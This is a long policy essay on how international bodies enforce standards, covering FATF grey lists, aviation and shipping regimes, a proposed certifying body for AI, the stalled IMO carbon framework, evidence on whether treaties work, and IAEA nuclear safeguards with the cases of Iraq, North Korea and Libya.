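FATF's own assessments show the same gap. In a 2022 review, it reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. About half had the laws needed to identify who really controlled a company, but only 9% were doing so effectively. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that the worldwide system against money laundering affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how much money criminals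 have, but the true share would have to be a hundred times higher for the system to look successful.

The threat of grey listing was recently enough to make Australia, a rich country, change its law. Australia had left lawyers, accountants and estate agents outside its money-laundering rules, which exposed it to a real risk of being listed, according to The Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026). In November 2024, ahead of its next evaluation, parliament extended the rules to them. That has almost removed the risk, but transitional rules let businesses rely on their old identification procedures until March 2029, so the evaluators will see little change in what businesses do.

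Poor countries have the opposite problem. FATF gave low marks to 84% of the outcomes it assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Some of these countries lack the staff to do better, and the Chayeses thought sanctions would not cure that kind of breach. When banks leave a country, they can also cut off charities and migrants who send money home. FATF has reminded governments that extra checks on Myanmar should not disrupt aid or remittances, but banks can't be forced to stay.

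### Aircraft and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, uses the same method for air safety, although its standards rest on a treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention. Each government licenses its own airlines and pilots, and ICAO audits the government. Other states may refuse to recognise licences from a country that does not meet ICAO's minimum standards. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later barred them from opening new routes there. Thailand created a new aviation regulator, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The restrictions applied even to careful Thai airlines, so all of them had a reason to press their government for reform.

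The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, writes the rules for ships, and port officials do much of the enforcing. A ship must follow the law of the country where it is registered, and owners can choose a country with lax supervision. So port officials board foreign ships and can detain those that fall short. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, ports must treat ships from states outside the treaty no more favourably than ships from states within it. European and North Atlantic port authorities also sort countries of registry into white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships from poorly rated countries face more inspections and delays, which cost their owners money.

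Both systems can work even if some governments are unwilling to punish violations. Authorities in Tokyo have leverage over airlines that want to land there, as authorities in Rotterdam do over shipping companies that want to unload there.

### Trager's standards body for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States ran nuclear programmes in identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build advanced AI on commercial networks that already span the world. These companies are rather like banks, which compete across borders while sharing the risk of a crisis.

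Trager had developed a version of this idea with Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and others in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual AI projects. States would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips, and certification could require a state to apply both restrictions. Without that requirement, a country that sold chips to everyone would profit from its neighbours' restraint.

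In Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, he sets out a plan to do this quickly. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI. Instead, a group of countries would create the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, as the G7 did with FATF, which he thinks they could do within months. Members would agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside monitoring and safety evaluations. Governments would also have to ensure that AI systems build their successors only under strict supervision and that someone can stop the process.

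The body would monitor compliance without sending inspectors to companies. It could read US laws and executive orders to learn whether firms must report AI incidents. To learn what happens in practice, it would use data from companies that supply compute to frontier model developers, along with information that leading developers agreed to share. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, which can reveal a large training run even if the provider cannot see its purpose.

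Countries that met the standards would receive certification, and the body would flag the others. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. They could refuse AI services from companies whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated country, and stop selling that country chips, cloud services and advanced models. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and that South Korea could withhold memory chips. The members could revise the standards quickly after an incident, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

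The compute data are the most useful part of the plan, because they address the problem that weakened FATF. A government's laws can require safety tests, but only records of what companies do can show that the tests happened. The data would also be the hardest part to obtain, since governments may treat information about their largest AI projects as a military secret. And a country that left a dangerous model unregulated could do harm before it was evaluated. Reforms could take longer still, since Côte d'Ivoire needed two years to leave FATF's grey list.

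Trager believes that China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The proposal depends most on this assumption, and recent talks at the IMO tested a similar one.

### The Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve draft rules to cut greenhouse gases from shipping (Schuler, 2025, *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*). The rules, known as the Net-Zero Framework, would have set two limits on a large ship's emissions per unit of energy used, one stricter than the other, and tightened both over time. A ship that exceeded either limit would have had to buy "remedial units", initially priced at $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would have gone into a fund that would, among other things, help developing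 countries switch to cleaner shipping.

The committee scheduled the adoption vote for October, when the rules would need two-thirds of the votes cast. Even if adopted, they could have failed if states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage had objected in writing. The Maritime Executive suggested that delegates had this risk in mind.

The United States could have refused to apply the rules to ships under its own flag. But few trading ships fly the American flag, and foreign ports would have charged the others, including many that carry American goods. To keep the charge off its trade, Washington had to stop other countries from adopting it. In August four members of Trump's cabinet attacked the charge as a "Global Carbon Tax" in the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. On 10 October the State Department threatened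 to retaliate against any country that voted for the framework, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Department of State*. The threats included sanctions, visa restrictions, tariffs and port charges.

On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, by the ship-design firm Herbert Engineering, says that opponents were close to the third they needed to defeat the framework. Before that vote could take place, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List.

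Some governments had changed sides since April. China and India voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained, according to CIMAC, an engine industry association. American pressure probably explains part of the shift. Herbert Engineering lists Panama, Liberia, the Bahamas and Malta among the former supporters that voted to adjourn or abstained, and all four run large ship registries and would be vulnerable to American port charges. Pressure is a less convincing explanation for China, which had been resisting American tariffs all year. Attendance had also risen, from 103 delegations to 127, and governments find it easier to postpone a decision than to vote against it.

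Support for the framework then recovered. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering it, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the committee's next session, which ended on 1 May, 59 states accepted the framework as the basis for further work, according to *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, a summary of a University College London analysis. But the committee also agreed to consider rival proposals. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that the State Department presented this as a success.

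The decision was due again in London on 4 December 2026, the day after Trager's article appeared. The committee agreed on the outline of a new text instead of holding the special session it had planned for the vote. The new text would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two limits with one that splits in two at some later date, and does not specify how strict it will be. It also lets a shipping company invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. The company could earn a return on those projects, so a firm that missed its target might make a profit.

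Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote. He said forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on guidelines and verification later, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. His concern is reasonable because the IMO relies on its members' ports and registries to apply its rules. Tonga warned that the hard arguments had only been postponed, and Tuvalu said it might take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*.

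The industry did not cause the delay. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wanted a global rule so that its members could order new ships with confidence and would not pay separate carbon charges in different regions. Its support did not change Washington's position, which suggests that American AI companies' requests for common standards may not do so either.

### Can the method bind the states that own the market?

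One likely reason small countries give in more easily is that members lose little by breaking off trade with them. If the break costs each side the same amount of money, a listed country with an economy of 100 might lose 5, or 5% of its income, while members with a combined economy of 10,000 lose 0.05%. If the listed country has an economy of 4,000 and loses 200, or 5% again, members with a combined economy of 6,000 lose 3.3%, and some of them will want an exception. The large country can also threaten members one at a time, as the United States did before the shipping vote, at little loss to itself.

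FATF has worked for more than thirty years partly because it has had the support of the United States, the largest market, which helped to found it. Banks fear its lists because they need access to dollars. American companies and law firms have had less to fear. FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, based on a visit in March. According to ABC Color, it gave the country high or substantial marks on nine of the eleven measures of effectiveness and judged that it fully or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations. But *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF gave the country its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies. It had given the same mark in 2016.

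Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the great majority of those covered. American lawyers, accountants and estate agents also remain outside comprehensive money-laundering rules, the same omission that led Australia to change its law. FATF gave the United States three years to correct the main weaknesses and put it under closer follow-up, but did not put it on the grey list. The ordinary rules justify that decision because the United States scored well in other areas. But the gap has lasted for a decade, and no bank will stop handling dollars because of it.

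Other governments have also backed down when a list named a rich partner. In February 2019 the European Commission put Saudi Arabia and four American territories on an EU list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Saudi Arabia and the United States protested, and the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list the following month.

AI differs from shipping and banking because other countries control parts of its supply chain that the United States cannot quickly replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors, as Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* explains. If the Netherlands and Germany withheld the machines and mirrors, chip factories would struggle to expand. But existing factories and data centres would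 keep running for years, and Washington could retaliate because American firms supply parts that ASML needs. So far, the Dutch government has used its control over these exports mainly to restrict sales to China, after American pressure.

The United States also holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 15% for China and 5% for the EU, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Trager's body would need data from the companies that run those chips, most of which are American. If the White House told them not to share it, the body could still demand records from data centres in member countries, and those countries could make access to their customers depend on safety tests, as LaForge and Orr propose, but neither step would reveal a training run in the United States. PYMNTS reports that LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a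 common safety agenda to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, which would be an obvious place to issue a founding declaration.

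## Do treaties change what states do?

Some researchers have pooled the evidence on many treaties, because single cases, such as the ozone agreement that supporters of treaties can cite or the Kyoto Protocol that sceptics can cite, don't show how treaties usually turn out. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest such attempt.

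### What 224 studies found

The review took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact in numbers, according to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. They covered 53 treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

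Only the trade and finance treaties reliably had the effects governments intended. NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, increased foreign investment and trade between industries, Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*. Studies also linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. A separate meta-analysis, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found a positive effect on average, although the estimates varied widely and were not all positive.

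In the other five fields the team found no measurable effect, and some treaties coincided with worse behaviour. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, suggests that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. That may be right, but every UN member except the United States has ratified this convention, most within a few years of 1989, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with. Other events in the 1990s could also have affected child labour.

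Studies of the Convention against Torture disagree. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, one found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that signing made torture more likely.

### Design, size and timing

Hoffman's team also compared four treaty features. Transparency rules make parties share information, oversight rules set up monitoring, complaint procedures let someone bring a grievance, and enforcement rules provide for penalties such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement rules were associated with better results. This counts against the Chayeses' approach, which relied mainly on reports, reviews and help, and against the Finnish-Norwegian statement on frontier AI, which mentions no penalties.

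Treaties also tended to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier says the better results came from groups of fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman think a text gets a little weaker each time negotiators seeking consensus have to accommodate another government. They also found that treaties from economic bodies such as the WTO, which has more than 160 members, had measurable effects, while treaties from UN agencies did not. But economic bodies mostly write economic treaties, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forum from that of the subject.

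A state becomes bound by a treaty at ratification, yet studies that measured change from signature found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier infers that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may matter more than the law that follows.

*Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between richer and poorer countries, found that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing these agreements but before ratifying them. They did so to win over groups in the partner country whose support its government needed for ratification. A researcher who looks only at changes after ratification would find the standards already in place and conclude that the agreement had changed nothing.

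### How much rests on two treaties

Poirier and Hoffman conclude from the enforcement finding that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. The evidence for this is thin. Down To Earth reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had such mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had any. So outside trade and finance, the comparison is between two environmental treaties and 31 treaties without enforcement mechanisms. Those two may have done better because of their subject, members or signing date. The study also cannot show whether enforcement mechanisms would help to control weapons, since no security treaty in it had one.

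Enforcement clauses made no difference among the trade and finance treaties, which worked with or without them. Penalties may still matter in trade, because a country can respond to a partner's tariff increase by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty doesn't provide for it.

Negotiators also choose when to include penalties. They may do so only where governments already agree on the goal, or the penalties may discourage the states most likely to cheat from joining. In both cases the treaty would do well even if nobody ever imposed a penalty. Other clauses affect who joins. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) found that promises of assistance substantially increased participation in environmental treaties, which fits China's and India's decisions to join the Montreal Protocol after it gained a fund.

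The review's pooled results don't show how much the treaties mattered. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists measures as different as economic growth, health and trade flows. To compare them, the team turned each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). This measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise. For example, if one study finds that a trade agreement raised trade by 4%, with a standard error of 1%, its Z is 4. If another finds that a weapons treaty cut the number of weapons programmes by 40%, with a standard error of 30%, its Z is only about 1.3, although the treaty may have had a far larger effect.

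This puts security treaties at a disadvantage. Trade economists have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, but only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and the team had few usable studies of security treaties. "No measurable effect" can therefore mean that a treaty failed or that nobody could measure what it did. An average can also hide a success. The evidence that the Montreal Protocol saved much of the ozone layer comes from measurements of the atmosphere and doesn't depend on how well the average environmental treaty worked.

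### States choose which treaties to join

States choose which treaties to join, which creates a selection problem. A state that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them, so it is likely to join early, and its later compliance may have nothing to do with the promise.

Comparing countries that join a treaty with those that don't can be badly misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have little interest in a weapon, and each has a 1% chance a year of trying to build it. The other 20 are keen, and each has a 10% chance. Then 78 of the uninterested countries and two of the keen ones join a treaty that has no effect on what any country does. The average chance of trying to build the weapon is about 1.2% a year among members and 9.1% among the rest. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the useless treaty had cut the danger by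 more than four-fifths.

To measure a treaty's effect, researchers need to compare members with non-members that were equally keen on its aims. Governments rarely say how keen they are, and researchers have argued for years about how to account for the most important difference when they cannot observe it. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty, under Article VIII of its founding agreement, not to restrict payments for trade and other everyday international business. Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, found in 2000 that governments that accepted the duty generally kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the treaty screened states more than it constrained them, because the conditions that led governments to accept the duty, including some that nobody could observe, explained most of their compliance.

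Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Willing states may be the first to join, and joining may still make it harder for them to change their minds later. They also objected that von Stein's method depended on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. They are right that evidence of screening doesn't prove that a treaty has no other effect, but it does mean that a good record of compliance alone cannot show that the treaty changed what states did.

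Slow trends cause a similar error. If governments become less brutal over several decades while more of them ratify a human rights treaty, the two changes will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that this can lead researchers to credit treaties with progress that would have happened anyway. Each year's figures are also close to the previous year's, so sixty years of data contain much less independent evidence than they appear to.

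### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, applied the selection problem to the content of treaties. They agreed with the Chayeses that states mostly comply and that punishment has played little part in this, but they thought it showed mainly that governments write treaties they can easily keep.

They compared this to a school board member who hears concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals waste money. She has not noticed that the orchestras with less practice now play easier music.

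Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only punishment is to suspend or end the deal. Under their assumptions, a threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it permanently protects a cut of only about 37%. Deeper cuts need some other penalty. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern holds whenever temptation grows faster than benefit.

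Several agreements fit the view that states readily keep treaties that require little of them, while more demanding treaties need credible penalties. The 1963 test ban required little of the superpowers, and they kept it easily. The Kyoto Protocol required real cuts from Canada without a credible penalty, and Canada left, while the Montreal Protocol backed its cuts with trade limits. The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with this view, since it eliminated a whole class of missiles and lasted about thirty years, although the only penalty for breaking it was that the other side could rearm.

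Depth is hard to measure. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's limit with conditions when states signed it, or with the earlier trend, and they call both methods crude. A missile freeze looks shallow because it requires no cuts to existing forces, but it is a large sacrifice if both sides had planned to double them. The Chayeses could also answer that treaties sometimes become deeper, as the Montreal Protocol did when its parties tightened the limits, though the parties already had trade restrictions to deter defectors.

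Amodei's proposals for an agreement with China range from shallow to deep. Few governments want anyone to use AI to design a biological weapon, so they could probably comply with a ban on it without much enforcement. Even perfect compliance would be poor evidence that they would accept his speed limit on self-improving AI, because a country might gain a great deal by breaking the limit.

### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce weapons programmes?

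Researchers have studied the selection problem most closely for nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a critique published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies of whether members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Six found that they are, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

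*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to correct for selection, the possibility that countries uninterested in nuclear weapons are more likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It uses observable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then matches countries inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of about 83%.

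CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that it proves causation. Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has strong reason to hide that wish. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggested that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but such a wish could have an effect that large.

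The results can also depend on how researchers date a handful of nuclear weapons programmes, because few countries have had one and nobody knows exactly when some of them ended. If a researcher dates the end of South Korea's programme to 1976, the country appears to have given up within a year of ratifying the treaty. If the researcher also counts the suspected later work, it appears to have cheated for years.

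Even in a comparison of perfectly matched states, American pressure might explain why members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed more restraint than non-members. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from Washington, but the statistics would count this as restraint by members. The treaty may have helped by making the American threats easier to justify, but comparing members with non-members cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of the pressure.

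The other problem is that the treaty may also have restrained countries outside it. If a country stayed unarmed because its neighbours had joined, the gap between members and non-members would understate the treaty's effect. The reassurance that Coe and Vaynman describe works this way. CSIS notes that the ideal experiment would compare our world with one in which the treaty never existed, and concludes that the question may have no statistical answer.

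### Evidence that could settle more of the argument

One way to estimate a treaty's effect is to predict what would have happened without it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* projected forward the smoking trend from before governments adopted the treaty in 2003, then compared the projection with how much people actually smoked. It found no sign that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline. This method also captures changes before ratification and among non-members, but it can mistake the effects of other events in 2003 for those of the treaty. Forecasts would be more convincing if governments published them before signing. Governments negotiating an agreement to slow AI development, for instance, could publish an estimate of how much compute companies would use without it.

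Researchers could test whether enforcement matters by following a single treaty as its penalties change, rather than comparing treaties that differ in many other ways. The WTO offers such a test. Since December 2019 its appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a trade dispute can stall the ruling by appealing. If members keep their tariff promises as before, formal enforcement probably mattered less than mutual interest or the fear of retaliation, whereas a rise in breaches would suggest it mattered more.

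CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty (the NPT) and its inspections. That record is weak evidence of the treaty's strength if most members never wanted a bomb, but much better evidence if some did. The most informative cases are therefore governments that inherited a promise they would not have made. Iran's is one, since the Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, nine years before the revolution that overthrew it.

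## Can a determined violator be stopped? The record on nuclear weapons

Since 2002 other governments have struggled to hold Iran to the promise the Shah made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iraq, North Korea and Libya also worked secretly towards a bomb while parties to the treaty, and outsiders responded with a mix of inspections, sanctions, deals and force.

### The bargain and the way out

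The NPT lets the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but they may not hand them to others or help others build them. The other members gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology and disarmament talks. Article IV of the full text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, describes the peaceful use of nuclear energy as an "inalienable right". Article VI requires disarmament negotiations in good faith but sets no deadline. The exchange is uneven because inspectors can look for a secret weapons programme, but nobody can measure whether a country is negotiating in good faith.

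India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so these three could join only by disarming. Changing the date would take an amendment, which any of the five recognised nuclear powers could block.

A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and state its reasons, but nobody has to accept them.

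The exit clause and the right to peaceful technology together allow a state to get most of the way to a bomb legally. A member may enrich uranium under inspection, build up a stock and then give three months' notice that it is leaving. The IAEA estimates that a state with highly enriched uranium in a common chemical form would need one to three weeks to turn it into metal bomb parts, if it had the workshops ready and had practised. Doing this during the notice period would break the treaty, because the state would still be a member, but it could finish before the Security Council agreed on a response.

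### How inspectors keep count

Each member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares all its nuclear material beyond the mining stage and the design of every plant that handles it, and inspectors visit to check. After that the work resembles an audit. For each plant and period, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

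A store that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 82 kg, 8 kg is missing.

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in nature. Some critics think the significant quantities are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to divide them by about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

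Accounts work well for a store of fuel rods, which inspectors can count. They work less well in a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, because some of the plutonium sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and a false alarm in only 5% of years without theft, they can rely on the yearly accounts only for thefts of at least about 264 kg (3.3 times the standard error), or 33 significant quantities.

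Inspectors therefore calculate balances more often at large plants and add other checks. They can put a tamper-proof seal on a measured container so that they don't have to measure it again, and cameras record what happens between visits. In one year, the IAEA had 25,600 seals in place, maintained 1,414 cameras and carried out 2,975 inspections and other field checks, while its staff spent 271 days in quarantine. Broken seals or missing cameras interrupt the record, and inspectors may not be able to restore it later.

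Inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, weigh and sample material, and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles. A cheat might replace real fuel with dummies, falsify the records or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors come more often when the material could be turned into a bomb more quickly, so they visit a store of plutonium much more often than a store of ordinary reactor fuel.

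All this works only at places the inspectors know about. Until the 1990s, routine inspections covered agreed points in declared plants. After discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that states can choose to sign. According to the IAEA, it gives inspectors information about a state's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and access to other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already working at the site. About three-quarters of the states with safeguards agreements have the protocol in force.

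### When inspectors find a breach

The IAEA's board of governors has 35 member states and can find a country in non-compliance by majority vote, so no single state has a veto. The board then calls on the country to correct the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also stop the IAEA's technical help, and on its recommendation the General Conference of all member states can suspend the country's membership rights. A government determined to build a bomb could easily withstand both penalties. Stronger measures depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can use its veto to protect an ally, or on states acting by themselves.

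The best-known cases turned out very differently.

| Country | Joined the NPT | What came to light | Main penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Secret enrichment, 1991 | Forced disarmament and trade sanctions | Programme ended |
| North Korea | 1985 | More plutonium work than declared, 1992 | UN sanctions, from 2006 | Left the treaty and built bombs |
| Libya | 1975 | Shipment of centrifuge parts, 2003 | None new; older sanctions over terrorism | Gave up its programme |
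| South Africa | 1991 | Six dismantled bombs, 1993 | None under the treaty | Remains disarmed |
| Iran | 1970 | Hidden enrichment plant, 2002 | UN sanctions, from 2006; bombing, 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb; uranium missing |

IAEA inspectors made the original discovery only in North Korea, which is also the only one of these countries that now has nuclear weapons.

### Iraq

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a secret and much better-funded weapons programme. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990,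 it also started a rush project to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel. American-led bombing interrupted the work in January 1991.

The Security Council's ceasefire terms then obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept trade sanctions in place until it did. Inspectors could now go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying giant magnets for separating uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September Iraqi officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand back documents about the bomb programme. Over the following years the IAEA destroyed or removed the key equipment and material.

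Iraq is the clearest case of outsiders stopping a determined violator. Stopping Iraq required a military defeat and an almost united Security Council, and the sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and told the Council the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. This did not reassure the United States, which invaded that month. In 2004, its own investigators concluded that Iraq's programme had ended in 1991.

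### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992, well past the treaty's deadline. It told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples came from several batches of different ages.

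In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site, Yongbyon, in 1994 but made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium work under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium and stopped the oil, after which North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. The deal's critics are probably right that North Korea cheated, and its defenders are probably right that the deal kept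 several bombs' worth of plutonium out of use for eight years.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council a month later, and that the treaty's members had still issued no statement on the withdrawal. The UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

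The Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the demand for a special inspection. By the end of 2017, after six tests, the Council had banned most North Korean exports and limited fuel imports. China had feared that North Korea might collapse, and by 2017 North Korea had bombs to protect it. An attack would also have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery.

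Inspectors went back to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new deal, but North Korea expelled them in 2009 and they have not returned. The IAEA now relies on satellite images and public information. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in November 2026 that another extension of the enrichment plant at Yongbyon looked complete from the outside, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

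### Libya and South Africa

Libya tried for decades to get nuclear weapons after joining the NPT. In the 1990s it turned to a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, which sold it a bomb design and centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors missed all this, but American and British spies discovered it. In October 2003 the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts, was diverted to an Italian port. In December Muammar Gaddafi announced he would give up the programme, and within weeks American aircraft were flying parts of it to Tennessee.

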